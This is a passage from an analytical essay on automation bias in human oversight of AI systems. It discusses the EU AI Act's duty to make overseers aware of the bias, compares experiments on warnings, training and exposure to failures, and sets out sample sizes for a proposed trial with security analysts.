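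Warnings can also appear at the moment of decision instead of in a course. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) reports on a workshop at which groups went through the same simulated nuclear crisis three times. In the third round, an AI system flagged points at which bias might enter, before the group discussed what to do. Pogrebna and Paul conclude that designers of such decision environments should make bias visible. The workshop can't show that the flags reduced bias, because every group saw them after two rounds of practice. Participants embraced the AI's output when it supported what they already thought and dismissed it when it didn't, which suggests a difficulty for training that deals only with over-reliance.

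### Whether awareness is the right duty

Critics object that an awareness duty makes the analyst responsible for a problem other people created. A software company chose the interface and a manager set the workload, and knowing about automation bias doesn't change either of them.

Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the AI Act places the explicit duty to make overseers aware of automation bias on the provider, which controls the interface and the instructions. But the deployer controls the workload, the training and much of the working environment. Article 26 requires deployers to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that lawyers should read Article 26 together with the provider's duty, so that deployers must also address the causes of automation bias that they control.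 This reading is plausible, but deployers can't yet be sure that a court would adopt it.

They also see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to display a notice. They think a notice alone would not be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and nobody can know whether a notice is effective without assessing its effects. If they are right, the Act implicitly requires some kind of measurement.

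A regulator would still find it hard to prove a breach from a single missed attack. In Bono's phishing trial, the miss rates for the planted attack were 46 per cent with the false label and 17 per cent without AI. Assuming that the false label never helped anyone spot the attack, the share of misses that it caused is:

(46 − 17) / 46 ≈ 63 per cent

Even these figures don't show which analysts would have missed the attack anyway, and most employers have never run such a comparison. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists who review the conditions of the work. A psychologist might find from the time stamps, for example, that an overseer approved cases too quickly to have read them. Another problem is that people disagree about the right answer in some decisions, such as whether a hiring process was fair.

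The duty could also encourage the opposite error. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a provider worried about liability for automation bias has a reason to make overseers doubt the system too much. If overseers then rejected correct output, the harm would fall on the deployer and the people the decisions affect. Lawmakers may have accepted this risk because they would rather tolerate some human error than let decisions shift to machines.

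In 2022, the policy scholar Ben Green made the more radical proposal of replacing human oversight with institutional oversight, according to *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. An organisation would have to justify its use of an AI system and evaluate it, subject to democratic review and approval. This would put the burden on the people who chose the tool. The proposal would suit a police force better than an intelligence agency, which may be unable to publish its evidence.

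Defenders of awareness duties can reply that the duties are a minimum, and that overseers need to know about the bias even if knowing isn't enough. The reply is strong for high-risk systems, because Article 14 combines awareness with duties about design. It is much weaker for a security operations centre, where the softened literacy duty may be the only one of these rules that applies. Provision G also mentions only training for reducing the bias.

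EU data protection law instead restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing an automated score could count as an automated decision if the score was decisive in a lender's decision, even though a person had the power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could make its staff aware of automation bias and still legally be making automated decisions. The test concerns what people do with the output, but it doesn't require anyone to count their errors.

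In 2025, Laux and Ruschemeier thought legislators were unlikely to amend the AI Act soon, so they looked to the technical standards that will spell out how to comply with it. The Omnibus followed a year later but left Article 14 unchanged, so the standards are still the most likely place for a duty to measure reliance. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the "gold standard" could be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias. Because of the cost, they expect little support for requiring this of every high-risk system, and they offer a checklist of known causes and remedies as an alternative. The standards could require planted-error tests only for the uses where a wrong match or risk score does the most harm, and a checklist for the rest.

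## Why the studies disagree and what would settle it

Reviewers who have read many of the same experiments disagree about whether anything reduces automation bias. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as success, since a lesson that prevents a third of the errors may look useful to one reviewer and inadequate to another. The reviewers also covered different years and professions. The rest of the disagreement is about facts, and settling most of it would require experiments that nobody has run.

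### What the reviews conclude

Kate Goddard made an early attempt to measure the bias across studies. Her review with Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt covered 74 papers and called the bias "fairly robust and generic", according to *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*. In her doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), she pooled four healthcare experiments that compared people who saw wrong computer advice with people who saw none. Those who saw the advice made the wrong decision 54 per cent of the time, against 42 per cent for the others. She put the relative increase in risk at 26 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 11 to 44.

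Goddard's evidence on remedies was mixed. Two experiments found that making people accountable reduced their errors, but another found no effect. Training reduced complacency more clearly than it reduced automation bias. She nevertheless concluded that accountability and training both improve how people rely on automation. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* is more pessimistic and reports that countermeasures, including exposure to automation failures, "have had little success". That is hard to reconcile with the Berlin experiments, in which students who had experienced real failures caught more of the later ones.

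Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments published between January 2015 and April 2025. They conclude that explanations make people more willing to accept an AI system but often don't make them more accurate, and that getting people to check more is the most promising remedy. They also say accountability lacks empirical support. Their date range excludes the older flight simulations, where accountability for accuracy did reduce errors, so on this point they rely mainly on the hiring experiment and an earlier review.

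About 9,000 of the 19,774 participants in the 35 experiments came from Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft survey. Romeo and Conti also draw on that survey when they write that AI literacy leads to appropriate reliance, although Horowitz and Kahn didn't teach anyone about AI.

One experiment in the review comes close to testing a warning on working professionals. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) gave 92 radiologists positive or negative information about AI before they read mammograms with its help. Romeo and Conti report that the information made no significant difference to the radiologists' diagnoses.

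The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the usefulness of remedies such as AI literacy depends heavily on the task, the users and the setting. This is probably right, but it doesn't help a manager choose a remedy unless someone works out which differences matter.

The table compares the main experiments on warnings, education and failure exposure. Each result gives the intervention group's figure first, then the comparison group's.

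| Study | People tested | Intervention | Comparison group | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bono | 56 security analysts who saw AI verdicts | Accurate error rates | None unwarned; 52 analysts without AI | Missed the planted attack | 46% v 17% without AI |
| Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues | 92 radiologists | Negative information about AI | Positive information | Diagnoses | No significant difference |
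| Vicente and Matute, experiment 1 | 123 students | "20% wrong" | No accuracy figure | Followed wrong labels | 13% v 29% |
| Vicente and Matute, experiments 2 and 3 | 198 adults, then 165 | General warning | No warning | Followed wrong labels | 17% v 30%, then 32% v 35% |
| *Check the box!* | 93 people choosing job applicants | Warning of possible errors | General information | Amount of checking | More checking |
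| Skitka, second experiment | 64 student crews | Lesson on over-reliance | Warning only | Errors of commission, out of six | 2.59 v 3.84 |
| Puppart and Aru | 36 school pupils | Short lesson on ChatGPT | Introduction only | Followed wrong advice; rejected correct advice | 49% v 56%; 37% v 19% |
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 physicians | 20-hour AI course | None untrained | Loss from wrong advice | 14 points |
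| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets | Military education | 702 members of the public, not randomised | Followed wrong advice | 8.3% v 18.2% |
| Bahner and colleagues | 24 engineering students | Missed alarms during practice | Warning only | Overlooked the first missed fault | 18% v 80% |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | 88 engineering students | One early false diagnosis | Warning only | Accepted a later false diagnosis | 5% v 20% |
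| Undergraduate thesis on a nuclear crisis | 79 people, mostly without expertise | One earlier false alarm | Reliable AI | Launched a strike | 9% v 31% |

The largest reductions in automation bias come from failure exposure, but those experiments tested students and members of the public, mostly in small groups. Averaging the results wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because the researchers measured different things and gave their comparison groups anything from no warning to an explicit one.

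### General and specific warnings

A general warning encourages an analyst to doubt every verdict equally. In Vicente and Matute's last two experiments combined, such a warning reduced the share of wrong labels that people followed by about 9 percentage points. More specific information has sometimes helped too. Goddard cites a 2006 experiment by McGuirl in which people relied on an aid more appropriately when it updated its confidence with each piece of advice than when it gave one overall figure. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Dikmen and Burns (2022) in which non-experts evaluated loans with an AI system. Those who were also given information about the subject relied less on the system's wrong predictions.

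The Estonian pupils are a counterexample. They saw screenshots of real mistakes by ChatGPT, yet they rejected more of its correct answers without clearly rejecting more of its wrong ones. This may be because they learned little from the screenshots about which puzzles ChatGPT would get wrong.

A fair comparison of general and specific warnings needs a tool with a known weakness, such as a tendency to label uploads to one file-sharing service harmless even when an intruder is stealing data. The researchers would tell some analysts only that the tool makes mistakes, and tell others about the problem with the file-sharing service. The specific warning is better if it leads analysts to accept fewer wrong labels on those uploads without rejecting many more correct ones. The researchers should also plant other kinds of errors, because an analyst who knows about one weakness may trust the tool more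 on other activity.

### Whether the effect lasts

The attention theory predicts that a warning's effect will fade as correct verdicts accumulate. Some evidence suggests that early experience of a system's errors has a longer-lasting effect. The Berlin students who saw a false diagnosis at the start were still checking more two hours later. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Nourani and colleagues (2022) in which people who saw a system's weaknesses first made fewer errors but later underestimated the system.

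None of these experiments resembles a month at work. Vicente and Matute's participants saw 50 correct labels, whereas an analyst who handles 200 alerts a day sees about 4,000 labels in four weeks.

Research on other security warnings has the same gap. Chiantera, Arciulo and Di Nocera (2026), in *Cybersecurity Warnings as Safety-Relevant Learning Mechanisms*, reviewed 17 studies of warnings about threats such as phishing. None tested whether the effect lasted or carried over to new situations. The review distinguishes complying with a warning, such as closing a phishing email because of an alert, from learning from it, such as later spotting a similar email without an alert. By that standard, an analyst who opens more logs on the day of a briefing has only complied.

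To find out whether a warning's effect lasts, researchers could plant wrong AI verdicts immediately after the warning, then again after four and twelve weeks of ordinary work. If the warned analysts accepted as many wrong verdicts as unwarned colleagues in the later tests, the effect would have worn off. The researchers would have to conceal the planted errors until the end, since revealing one would make the study a test of failure exposure as well as of the warning.

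Studies would also need to test people without the tool at each stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which, within three months of AI being introduced, clinicians became 6 per cent worse at detecting tumours without it. If analysts lose skill in the same way, they will miss more attacks at twelve weeks even if they trust the tool no more than before.

### What a check costs

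Those who would redesign the work argue that warnings fail when checking takes too long. Their best evidence is an experiment, also cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct the system's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. However, the extra effort was in fixing errors rather than finding them, so some participants may have noticed a mistake and left it alone.

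Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) studied people solving mazes with AI help. According to Romeo and Conti's summary, explanations can reduce over-reliance, but only under certain conditions, and an easy explanation helps more when the task is hard. This could explain why other experiments have found explanations useless or harmful, since an explanation saves no time if it takes as long to read as the original evidence.

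The effort of checking can't fully explain automation bias, though, because some people in the tissue-sorting and Berlin experiments accepted wrong advice with the contrary evidence in front of them.

An experiment could separate these explanations by varying how much effort checking takes. Half of the analysts could open the log with one click, and the rest would have to search four systems to find it. Half of each group would receive a warning, and the software would record who opened the log. If the warning helped only the analysts with one-click access, the employer should spend its money on the interface. If many analysts opened the log and still accepted the wrong label, easier access would do little for them, and practice with real failures would be worth trying.

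### Training or selection

West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public, but the academy had selected them, and they were better at identifying aircraft. The same problem affects a wound-care study by Kücking and colleagues (2024), which tested 210 nurses and physicians. According to Romeo and Conti, staff trained in wound treatment followed the AI's wrong advice less often. People who choose such training may already be more interested in wounds, or better at judging them.

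Skitka assigned instructions to her students at random, so selection can't explain why those taught about over-reliance made fewer errors of commission. That is good evidence that teaching can change behaviour, but the lesson lasted minutes and she tested its effect straight away. Her experiment doesn't show how much of the cadets' advantage came from years at an academy.

The simplest way for a company to test an AI course is to use a waiting list. It could choose half of its analysts at random to take the course now and send the rest three months later, so nobody would be denied the training. Before the second group starts, it would test everyone on the same planted errors. If the trained analysts accepted fewer of them, the course would be the likely reason.

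### Students, physicians and working analysts

Experience gives some protection against automation bias, but the amount varies. Romeo and Conti describe a study in which Bond and colleagues (2018) asked 30 physicians to read heart traces. When the automated diagnosis was wrong, cardiology fellows were right 42 per cent of the time and the other physicians 27 per cent. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment showed a similar pattern.

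Selten and colleagues (2023) gave 124 police officers AI recommendations about burglaries, robberies and stabbings and found no evidence of automation bias. Romeo and Conti attribute this result to confirmation bias, saying the officers accepted recommendations that matched their own judgment and doubted those that didn't. They also object that such studies overlook people who say they distrust AI but follow its wrong advice.

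The distinction matters in security work because most alerts are harmless, so a false "harmless" label usually agrees with what the analyst already expects. She may dismiss the alert because of the label, because of her expectation, or because each reinforces the other. Bono's control group is valuable because its analysts worked unaided, which shows how many attacks analysts miss through expectation alone. But the study can't show whether the label would have misled analysts who expected an attack.

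There is one hint that lay results may apply to analysts. Wrong advice raised error rates above those of unaided people by 29 points among Bono's analysts and by 28 points among the warned participants in Vicente and Matute's third experiment. The tasks were so different that this similarity could easily be a coincidence.

A direct test would have students and working analysts sort the same simplified queue of phishing emails, with a random half of each group warned about AI error. Analysts will probably make fewer mistakes overall, so researchers should compare the share of mistakes the warning prevents in each group. If the shares are similar, researchers could try out new warnings on students and test only the most promising ones on analysts, who are scarce.

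### A decisive trial

One large trial could address most of these disagreements. It would recruit working analysts from several security operations centres who use the same triage tool, and randomly assign them to one of four half-hour sessions:

| Group | Content of the session |
|---|---|
| No warning | How to use the tool's menus and search functions |
| General warning | The same, plus a statement that the tool can be wrong |
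| Specific warning | The same, plus the kinds of alert that the tool most often mislabels |
| Failure exposure | A practice queue with real past errors, which the instructor reveals |

The analysts would then return to their ordinary work. The researchers would plant copies of old attacks, falsely labeled "harmless", among their alerts immediately after the session and again four and twelve weeks later. Only some of these attacks would be of the kind named in the specific warning. The software would record whether analysts opened the log. It would also record how often they rejected correct labels, because otherwise a group that rejected every label would appear to have done best.

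The trial could compare the sessions without an unaided group, because all four groups would see the same planted attacks. It would still need an unaided group to measure how much automation bias remained after the best session, but that group could be smaller.

Colleagues who sit together will talk, so a tip about the tool's weak spot could reach the other groups within a day. Assigning whole teams to the same session would prevent this, but the trial would then need more people because teammates also share habits.

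### How many analysts it would take

Suppose that unwarned analysts accept 30 per cent of the planted wrong verdicts, and that the researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a session that reduces this to 20 per cent. If each analyst makes one such decision, the number needed in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 per cent limit on false positives and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. The middle bracket measures how much results vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the difference the researchers hope to detect. Four groups would need about 1,160 analysts in total. Telling two good sessions apart would take more, because if one reduced acceptance to 25 per cent and the other to 20, each group would need about 1,090 analysts.

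Planting several errors for each analyst reduces these numbers, but by less than one might expect. Ten decisions by one person contain less information than single decisions by ten people, because someone who accepts one wrong label is likely to accept the next. If each analyst makes *m* decisions and *ρ* is the correlation between any two decisions by the same person, the number of analysts needed becomes:

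*n* = 290 × (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*) / *m*

If each analyst's decisions were unrelated to one another, ten planted errors per analyst would reduce the group from 290 to 29. But people in the tissue-sorting task were very consistent. The spread of error rates among warned participants in the third experiment implies a correlation of about 0.63. At that level, three planted errors per analyst would reduce the group to about 220, and ten only to about 190. Security alerts vary more than tissue samples, so analysts may be less consistent. With a correlation of 0.2, three errors would reduce the group to 135 and ten to about 80.

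Consistency also makes a test before the session worthwhile. The researchers could plant three errors in that test and adjust for each analyst's starting score. If the scores before and after had a correlation of 0.5, the group could shrink from 220 to about 160. The analysts must not learn about these early errors either.

Most of the experiments in the table are far smaller than this. In Bono's trial, 56 people saw the verdicts. With groups of that size and one decision per person, a trial would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a session's effect only if the session reduced acceptance from 30 per cent to about 10. The Berlin experiment, with 44 students in each group, could miss even a reduction of that size. In Vicente and Matute's last two experiments, the groups that saw AI labels had 81 to 100 people each, with ten wrong labels per person, which is well short of the 190 needed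 with participants this consistent. Only the public sample in the West Point comparison exceeds 290, and it was not randomised.

Goddard calculated a much lower figure when she planned her own experiment on family doctors' prescribing. She estimated that 36 people per group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the 12-point effect from her four pooled studies. But her calculation used a spread close to that between the averages of those studies, about 20 percentage points, and individuals usually differ more than averages do. Had she used the 38-point spread from Vicente and Matute's third experiment and changed nothing else, she would have needed about 130 per group. Too few doctors responded to meet even the smaller target, and she had to drop her comparison between people with and without time pressure.

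No single operations centre could supply 1,160 analysts, or even half that number. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions "reliance drills", in which organisations periodically test whether staff depend too much on AI. If several employers ran these drills, planted the same errors, randomised the same four sessions and shared the results, they could build up the sample over a year or two. Each would also learn how often its own analysts accept a wrong verdict.
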